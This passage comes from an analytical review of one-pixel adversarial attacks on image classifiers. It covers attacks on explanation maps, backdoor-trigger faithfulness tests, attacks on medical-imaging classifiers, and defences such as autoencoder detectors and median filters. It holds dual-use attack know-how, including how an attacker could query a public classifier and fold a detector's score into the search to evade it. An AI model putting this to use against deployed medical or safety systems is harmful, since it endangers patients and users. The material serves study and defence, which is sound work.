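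Across three image collections and three versions of CLIP, the attack changed no class probability by more than 0.4 percentage points on average. The overlap (IoU) between the highest-scoring patches in the explanation maps before and after the attack ranged from 0.450 to 0.867. If both sets have the same size, between about 62 and 93 percent of the top patches stayed in place.

In a separate comparison, Babadi and Karimipour limited X-Shift to changes of 4/255 and allowed FGSM and PGD changes 32 times as large. FGSM and PGD, which change the label, moved the maps further. On one network, their overlaps were between 0.15 and 0.20, against 0.23 for X-Shift. X-Shift's advantage is that it keeps the label and uses a much smaller change. Because the size limits differ so much, the comparison can't show whether flipping the label itself makes a map move further.

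The evidence that X-Shift needs each part of its design is also weak. Lower overlap means a larger shift in the explanation map, and the version designed only to preserve the prediction had the lowest overlap in the test, 0.724, compared with 0.786 for the full attack. Yet the researchers describe this version as barely changing the map.

### Whether an unstable map is wrong

These attacks test the more defensible third premise, since both the image and the output stay nearly the same. But even this premise can fail. Take a network that returns the larger of two pixel values:

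$$S = \max(a, b)$$

With $a = 0.51$ and $b = 0.50$, the score is 0.51. The score changes with very small changes to $a$ but not to $b$, so the gradient map highlights only $a$. Swapping the two values leaves the score at 0.51, but the map now highlights only $b$. Changing each input by 0.01 has moved the map completely, yet both maps correctly describe the effect of a very small change.

Ghorbani and colleagues defend gradient maps in the same way, writing that the map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images and that the network itself is fragile. This defence works for plain gradients but less well for guided backpropagation, which alters the gradients as they pass back through the network. Subramanya and colleagues add that the altered image may contain stronger evidence for the same class in a new place, in which case the map should move.

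The defence applies only to very small changes, and people rarely want to know only about those. In the first case, setting $a$ to zero lowers the score by only 0.01, because $b$ then determines the score. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the map that the network depends on $a$ and not on $b$.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the instability with geometry. All images with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the score. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* draws the same contrast: *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes attacks on labels as crossing the decision boundary and attacks on maps as moving along it. For a network with smooth units, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

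$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0)$$

where $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, $d$ is the distance between two images along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature. ReLU creates sharp kinks in the surface. When the researchers replaced ReLU with a smooth curve while computing the map, they recovered the original maps from the manipulated images. SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies had a similar effect. In the example with two pixels, averaging over enough noise would give $a$ and $b$ about half the weight each, before and after the swap.

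However, a stable map is not necessarily more faithful, because the smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the ReLU network that makes the prediction.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Other tests check faithfulness without an attack. A deletion test removes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the class probability falls. An insertion test adds those pixels to a blank or unrelated image and measures how far the probability rises. If the map is faithful, both changes should be large.

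He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, applied such tests to ten explanation methods, using the top 10 percent of pixels. The tests worked on handwritten digits. But on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, deleting random pixels lowered the probability more than deleting the pixels most of the methods chose. A random choice uses no information about the network, so the test must have been measuring something other than faithfulness.

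The likely reason is that the altered images no longer resemble the training data. He and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with a program that detects unusual images:

| Images | Share detected as unusual |
|---|---|
| Original test images | 10.15% |
| Top pixels added to another photograph | 58.66% |
| Top pixels deleted | 64.24% |
| Top pixels added to a black image | 99.99% |

One-pixel attacks illustrate this objection, since a single oddly coloured pixel is enough to change the label on some images. Deleting 10 percent of a CIFAR-10 photograph turns about 102 pixels black, so the probability may fall because the black pixels introduced something new rather than because important evidence disappeared. Deleting random pixels could lower the probability more than deleting a compact region because it scatters isolated dots over the whole image.

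Restoring an attacked pixel avoids much of this problem because it removes the pixel's effect by bringing back the real photograph instead of leaving a black patch. A researcher could restore the attacked image block by block, starting with the brightest on the map, and count how many blocks it takes to bring back the old label. If only the block with the attacked pixel matters, a random order on an 8 × 8 map would take 32.5 blocks on average, and the order given by a map that identifies the cause should take far fewer.

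### Randomised networks and planted triggers

A model-randomisation check replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and compares the maps from before and after. A map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the broader requirement that maps should respond to changes in the model and in the labels. The program that looks only for unusual colours would fail the randomisation check because it gives the same map for every network.

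Passing the randomisation check does not prove that a map is faithful, because the check tests only whether the map depends on the network. The patch test checks whether the map highlights the right place. Subramanya and colleagues chose Grad-CAM partly because it had performed well on randomisation checks, but its maps still failed to highlight the patch.

He et al. proposed three tests that follow a gradual change instead of deleting pixels. In two of them, the researchers create a backdoor by training the network to predict a chosen class whenever a small trigger is present, such as a white 4 × 4-pixel square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image.

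- The first test tracks the network while it learns the trigger. As the probability of the chosen class rises, the map should cover more of the trigger.
- The partial-trigger test keeps the trained network fixed and reveals the trigger bit by bit, from 10 to 100 percent.
- The evolving-model test needs no trigger. It checks whether the map changes most during the stages of training in which the loss changes most.

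Each test gives a correlation between the two trends. In examples from the study, gradient saliency had a correlation of 0.979 while the network was learning the trigger but −0.880 in the partial-trigger test, so a method can pass one test and fail another. Integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.948 in the partial-trigger test. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients averaged 0.62 across all three tests and occlusion averaged 0.71. The study did not include Grad-CAM.

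The correlation can be high even when the map covers little of the trigger. For example, if the probability rises from 10 to 50 to 90 percent while the map's coverage of the trigger rises from 1 to 2 to 3 percent, the correlation is a perfect 1. The two backdoor tests also require special training and assume that the network has learned the trigger as intended.

A one-pixel attack could provide a similar test on an ordinary network. Researchers could change the pixel's colour from its original value to its attack value in ten steps, recording the adversarial class's lead over the original class and the map's value at the pixel. A map of the difference between the two classes should change with that lead. A map that responds only to unusual colours would probably brighten in the same way at pixels where changing the colour does not affect the lead, so the test needs some of those pixels as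 a control.

### How prediction and map can come apart

In the patch experiment, a region can change the label while Grad-CAM leaves it dark, so a dark region may still have caused the prediction. The attacks on explanations can change the map while the label and its probability stay almost the same, so a changed map does not prove that the prediction has changed. Because most of these attacks deliberately target the map, they show that such mismatches are possible, but not how often they occur after an ordinary one-pixel attack.

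There is also a mathematical reason why predictions alone do not determine a gradient map. Suppose two neighbouring pixels $a$ and $b$ have the same value in every photograph in a collection. A network that computes $S = a$ and one that computes $S = b$ give identical predictions on the whole collection, but their gradient maps highlight different pixels, and each map is faithful to its own network.

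*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) generalises this idea. Realistic images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. By a known theorem, a function defined on such a surface can extend to the whole space with any chosen derivatives at right angles to the surface. The paper uses this theorem to argue that someone can train a network to give almost any gradient map without changing its predictions on realistic images.

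A one-pixel attack usually moves an image off the surface where ordinary photographs lie, because photographs rarely contain a single pixel with a very different colour. Raising only $a$ changes the first network's score but not the second's, as their gradient maps indicate. The part of a map that cannot be checked with ordinary photographs may therefore matter most for a one-pixel attack.

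## Applied studies: medical images, detection and repair

Researchers have run one-pixel attacks on classifiers for tissue samples, X-rays, skin photographs, and retina and ultrasound scans. Some attacks made a classifier miss signs of disease, and others made it report disease where there was none. Defences either detect attacked images or try to repair them, and only some use explanation maps.

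### Attacks on a breast-cancer classifier

In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020), Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues attacked a public IBM classifier that detects mitoses (dividing cells) in breast tissue. The images were 64 × 64 pixel patches cut from TUPAC16, a collection of 500 digitised microscope slides. The classifier gives each patch a score from 0 (normal) to 1 (mitosis).

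The researchers used only clear cases: patches with mitoses that scored at least 0.9, and normal patches that scored at most 0.1. They searched for attacks with differential evolution, using 200 candidates and at most 100 generations, and counted an attack as successful if the score crossed 0.5.

| Direction of attack | Patches tried | Searches counted | Reported successes | Share of all patches tried |
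|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitosis to normal | 5,343 | 3,749 | 3,407 (91%) | 64% |
| Normal to mitosis | 80,725 | 205 | 173 (84%) | 0.2% |

The reported success rates of 91 and 84 percent leave out every search that stopped right after the first 200 candidates. The program stopped when the candidates' scores were almost equal, which happened for 30 percent of the mitosis patches and 99.7 percent of the normal ones. These searches tried only 200 of about 69 billion possible changes, although a stricter stopping rule did not increase the number of successes.

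The 84 percent figure is also inconsistent with the other results. If 84 percent of the 205 attacks had raised the score above 0.5, the median score would also be above 0.5, but the paper reports a median of 0.31. The figure may instead be the share of scores that stayed below 0.5, which would leave 32 successes, or 0.04 percent of the normal patches.

Korpihalkola and colleagues write that changing one pixel of a slide can reverse the automatic diagnosis, but each attack changed the label of only one small patch. Pathologists judge how fast a tumour is growing partly by counting mitoses, and hiding one mitosis would usually lower the count by one.

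The changed pixel was easy to see. It was most often pure yellow, which stands out against reddish tissue, and the researchers expected such attacks to be easy to detect.

Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen, in *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, then looked for less visible pixels on the same classifier. To hide a mitosis, their search minimised

$$f(x') = 0.6\,g(x') + 0.4\,h(x')$$

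where $g$ is the classifier's score and $h$ is the difference between the pixel's colour and the average colour of its eight neighbours. Suppose a yellow pixel lowers the score to 0.10 but has a colour difference of 0.5, while a brown one lowers it to 0.20 with a difference of 0.2. The totals are 0.26 and 0.20, so the search prefers the brown pixel.

Making the changed pixel blend in with the image made the attack much less effective. Between 10 and 20 percent of 1,771 mitosis patches had their scores fall below 0.5, and the median score stayed at 0.94. When the attack tried to make normal patches look like mitosis, none of the 2,849 patches scored above 0.43. The most successful pixels were brown. Korpihalkola and colleagues say that a person would find the change hard or impossible to see, but they report no test with human viewers.

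### X-rays, retina scans and ultrasound

In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023) found the opposite pattern on three other kinds of image. Their one-pixel attacks often made a ResNet50 classify healthy images as diseased, but rarely the reverse.

| Images | Healthy to diseased | Diseased to healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 64% | 0% |
| Retina scans, three diseases | 62% | 0% to 3% |
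| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 and other pneumonia | 21% | 1.5% to 4% |

Part of this imbalance comes from the design of the tests. On the retina and COVID-19 images, an attack on a healthy image could target any disease, while an attack on a diseased image had to produce the single label "normal". This does not explain the pneumonia result, because that classifier has only two classes. However, the classifier misclassified 35 percent of healthy X-rays as "pneumonia" before any attack, so many of the remaining healthy images may have been close to the decision boundary.

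The attacks in the study succeeded most often, 85 to 95 percent of the time, against a classifier that can assign up to 14 diseases to one chest X-ray. An attack counted as a success if it added or removed any one of these diagnoses. Tsai and colleagues trained this classifier without healthy images, so the 95 percent success rate on healthy X-rays is weak evidence of how well the attack would work against a classifier trained on healthy images too.

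A single faulty pixel can have the same effect as an attack. *One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis* (Huang, Sahel and colleagues, 2025) compared one-pixel attacks with a simulated device fault that turned one pixel black, on breast ultrasound scans classified by a ResNet-50. The attack changed 17 correct predictions and the black pixel changed 29. If the attack was free to choose black, it must have missed at least 12 scans whose predictions a single pixel could change.

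Huang and colleagues also measured the network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random units switched off. Uncertainty usually rose after the pixel change, and it was already higher beforehand for the scans that the network then misclassified. In some regions, however, a black pixel changed the prediction and lowered the uncertainty, so a warning based on uncertainty would miss those errors.

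### What an attacker would need

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) notes that studies of attacks on medical images have often assumed full access to the model. A one-pixel attack needs only the classifier's scores and a way to alter the image before the classifier receives it. The first attack on the breast-cancer classifier used about 9,000 queries per mitosis patch, judging by its average of 44 generations. An attacker could run these queries privately because the classifier is public.

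To attack a hospital's private classifier, an attacker would have to query the real system or practise on a substitute model. A substitute may be of little use, because the three CIFAR-10 networks that Zhao and colleagues tested had mostly different vulnerable pixels.

The attacker also needs access to the image at the right stage of processing. Tsai and colleagues changed pixels after shrinking the images to 224 × 224. One pixel at that size corresponds to about 21 pixels of a 1,024 × 1,024 X-ray, so changing a single pixel in the original file would usually have a much weaker effect. The breast-cancer attack avoids this problem because its classifier uses 64 × 64 patches directly.

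These experiments used research image collections, so they show that the classifiers are vulnerable but do not document an attack on a working hospital. A chest doctor whom Tsai and colleagues interviewed thought one altered image would rarely change a patient's treatment. Doctors look at several images and the patient's records, and they can order further tests. He considered an attack dangerous only if it changed the result from diseased to healthy, because a false alarm leads to more checks. By that standard, the attack on the breast-cancer classifier is the more worrying one, since it mostly hid mitoses.

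### What a moved map means for a clinician

Suppose an attack makes a classifier label normal tissue as mitosis. If the explanation map highlights the changed pixel, a pathologist who looks there will find a yellow dot and no dividing cell, so the map helps expose the error. If the map highlights a dark nucleus instead, it may make the false label more convincing.

Explanation maps are less helpful when an attack hides a mitosis. The classifier then labels the image "normal", and a map for that label has no particular region to highlight. If the pixel weakened the evidence for a mitosis, the mitosis map may fade and look as it would for healthy tissue. A pathologist who checks only the highlighted regions could therefore miss the cell.

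A moved map does not prove an attack either. Rasaee (2021), in *Explainable AI and susceptibility to adversarial attacks*, showed that small changes to breast ultrasound scans can move the highlighted area while the predicted class stays the same. A clinician also sees only one version of the image and so has no earlier map for comparison.

A user study could test whether maps help clinicians in practice. Researchers would show clinicians attacked and clean images, with and without maps, and count how many wrong labels the clinicians accept. The interview with the chest doctor does not settle this, because his reported comments are about altered images, not maps.

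### Detectors that use explanations

A detector does not have the clean image, so it has to compare the explanation with what is normal for the predicted class. A simple version averages the maps of many clean images of class $c$ to get a typical map $\bar M_c$, and raises an alarm if

$$d\big(M(c,x),\, \bar M_c\big) > \tau$$

where $d$ is a measure of the difference between two maps and $\tau$ is a threshold. This works best if clean maps look alike. The breast-cancer classifier learned from patches with the mitosis in the centre, so a mitosis map with its peak in a corner would be suspicious. In ordinary photographs, a dog can be anywhere, and a map with its peak in a corner may be perfectly normal.

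*ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) both combine detectors based on different explanation methods. An attacker who can keep one explanation map looking normal, as in the patch experiments by Subramanya and colleagues, would have to fool several methods at once.

*Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* separates tests on types of attack the detector was trained on from tests on new types. This distinction matters for one-pixel attacks because a detector trained on small changes to the whole image may miss a large change to one pixel.

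Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used SHAP values for the units in the network's second-to-last layer instead of a map over the image. Their CIFAR-10 network has 64 such units and ten classes, which gives 640 SHAP values per image. A second network learned to distinguish clean images from attacked ones using these values. It can detect an attack but not show where the image was altered.

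On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUC of 0.966, meaning that an attacked image got a higher suspicion score than a clean one in 96.6 percent of random pairs. For attack types not seen in training, the AUC was 0.965. Fidel and colleagues describe four attacks in detail: FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. None of these is limited to a single pixel, so the result may not carry over to one-pixel attacks.

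Even a good detector can produce too many false alarms if attacks are rare. Fidel and colleagues report high detection rates for most attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If a hospital checked 10,000 images and one was an attack, a detector with that false-alarm rate would raise about 500 false alarms and detect at most one attack.

They left attackers who know about the detector to future work, saying such attacks are difficult because SHAP values do not provide usable gradients. But differential evolution does not need gradients, so an attacker with access to the detector's suspicion score could add it to the search as a penalty, like the penalty for map brightness described earlier. This would slow each evaluation, and the search might find no pixel that both fools the classifier and evades the detector.

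### A detector without an explanation map

Alatalo, Sipola and Kokkonen (2022), in *Detecting One-Pixel Attacks Using Variational Autoencoders*, built a detector for the attacks on the breast-cancer classifier. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network reduced the 12,288 colour values of a patch to 500 numbers. Because it was trained only on unattacked images, it reproduced the tissue well but left out the altered pixel.

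The detector measures the difference between the image $x$ and its reconstruction $y$ by

$$D(x,y) = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - y_i|^7\Big)^{1/7}$$

The high exponent makes one large error count for more than thousands of small ones. Suppose every colour value has an error of 0.05, and an attack raises the error of three values to about 0.8. With an exponent of 2, the total rises by only 3 percent, from 5.5 to 5.7, but with an exponent of 7 it rises from 0.19 to 0.94.

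The detector caught 7,993 of 8,484 images with a changed pixel. Only 322 of the changes had flipped the classifier's label, and the detector caught all of those. With only 322 images, its true miss rate for label-flipping changes could still be almost 1 percent. Alatalo and colleagues show one false alarm but do not state how often they occurred, so their result is hard to compare with the SHAP detector's.

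They did not test the blended pixels or an attacker who knows about the detector. In the calculation above, a pixel whose three values have errors of 0.3 would raise the total to only 0.35. The detector could miss it if the threshold were too high, but lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms.

### Repairing the region that a map highlights

Kao, Chen and colleagues, in *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques*, a paper from the EUSIPCO 2022 conference, used explanation maps to recover the correct label. They reasoned that a self-driving car cannot just discard a suspicious image. Their first method has four steps:

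1. A detector, which they assume to be perfect, identifies the attacked image.
2. Integrated Grad-CAM, a version of Grad-CAM that uses integrated gradients, marks the region that supports the wrong label.
3. The program replaces randomly chosen pixels in this region with pixels from a blurred copy of the image, or deletes them.
4. It repeats this several times, classifies the results and uses them to choose the final label.

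Their second method, based on the iGOS technique, searches for a mask that lowers the probability of the wrong label when the masked parts are blurred. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of correctly repaired images across seven versions of FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Repair method | CIFAR-10 | 15 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Grad-CAM and blur | 20–45% | 44–75% |
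| iGOS and JPEG compression | 42–94% | 73–98% |
| Autoencoder | 29–73% | 64–71% |
| Blurring the whole image | 22–32% | 11–32% |
| JPEG compression alone | 0–40% | 26–87% |

Against every attack on ImageNet, blurring only the region marked by Integrated Grad-CAM worked better than blurring the whole image, so the map provided some useful information. But the autoencoder, which needs no map, did better than blurring the marked region in six of the seven ImageNet tests and all seven CIFAR-10 tests.

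The ImageNet comparison probably used fewer than 30 images per attack, since nearly all the success rates, apart from the autoencoder's, match fractions with denominators between 23 and 29. With 28 images, a success rate of 54 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points. The autoencoder's rates do not fit the pattern, so Kao and colleagues may have tested it on different images.

The iGOS method may do better because it directly measures which changes lower the score of the wrong label, while Grad-CAM estimates the important region from gradients. But if the detector flags a clean image by mistake, iGOS lowers the probability of the correct label in the same way. Results that assume a perfect detector leave out this harm, because clean images then never go through the repair.

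Kao and colleagues did not test one-pixel attacks. The Grad-CAM repair could work on them only if the highlighted region contained the changed pixel and the program replaced that pixel in enough runs. If each run replaces 40 percent of the region's pixels, the attacked pixel remains in 60 percent of the runs, and the wrong label may win the vote. Replacing 80 percent would remove it more often but damage more of the real image. The attackers in the study know everything about the classifier but do not adapt their attacks to the repair.

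### Filters and compression

A median filter replaces each colour value with the median of the nine values in the 3 × 3 block centred on it. If a pixel's value is 255 and its neighbours' values are 97, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102 and 103, the filter changes the 255 to 100. A user can apply the filter without knowing which pixel the attacker changed or what the classifier predicts.

An attacker who knows about the filter can run the search on the filtered image, but one pixel then has little influence. It belongs to nine blocks and can move each block's median by at most one place in the ranking. In a smooth area, this hardly changes the image. At a sharp edge, the next value in the ranking may be very different, so the filter does not rule out every attack. With five changed pixels, an attacker can control a block's median.

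JPEG compression also weakens an isolated pixel. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Changing one pixel's brightness by 200 typically changes the strength of each pattern by 25. In a block of otherwise uniform brightness, rounding to multiples of more than 50 would remove most of this change, but gentler compression would keep much of it. Kao and colleagues got weak results for JPEG against attacks on the whole image, but these results don't show how well it works against a one-pixel attack.

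Filters can also be used to detect attacks. Feature squeezing classifies an image before and after smoothing it or reducing its number of colours, and flags it as attacked if the outputs differ too much. According to a summary by Fidel and colleagues, it detected 84.5 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 images at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The attacks included one that limits the number of changed pixels, though not to a single pixel.

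Morshed and colleagues list pixel restoration among the main defences against one-pixel attacks. It replaces only the suspicious pixel, so it should do less damage to clean images than a median filter, which can erase details one pixel wide. However, it may replace the wrong pixel, especially if the attacker has blended the altered pixel's colour into its surroundings.

The accuracy lost on clean images depends on how many of them go through the repair filter. If a classifier is 93 percent accurate on clean images and 85 percent accurate after filtering, filtering every image lowers accuracy by 8 points. If a detector sends only 5 percent of clean images to the filter, and these are no harder to classify than the rest, the loss is 0.4 points. But every attack the detector misses reaches the classifier unfiltered.
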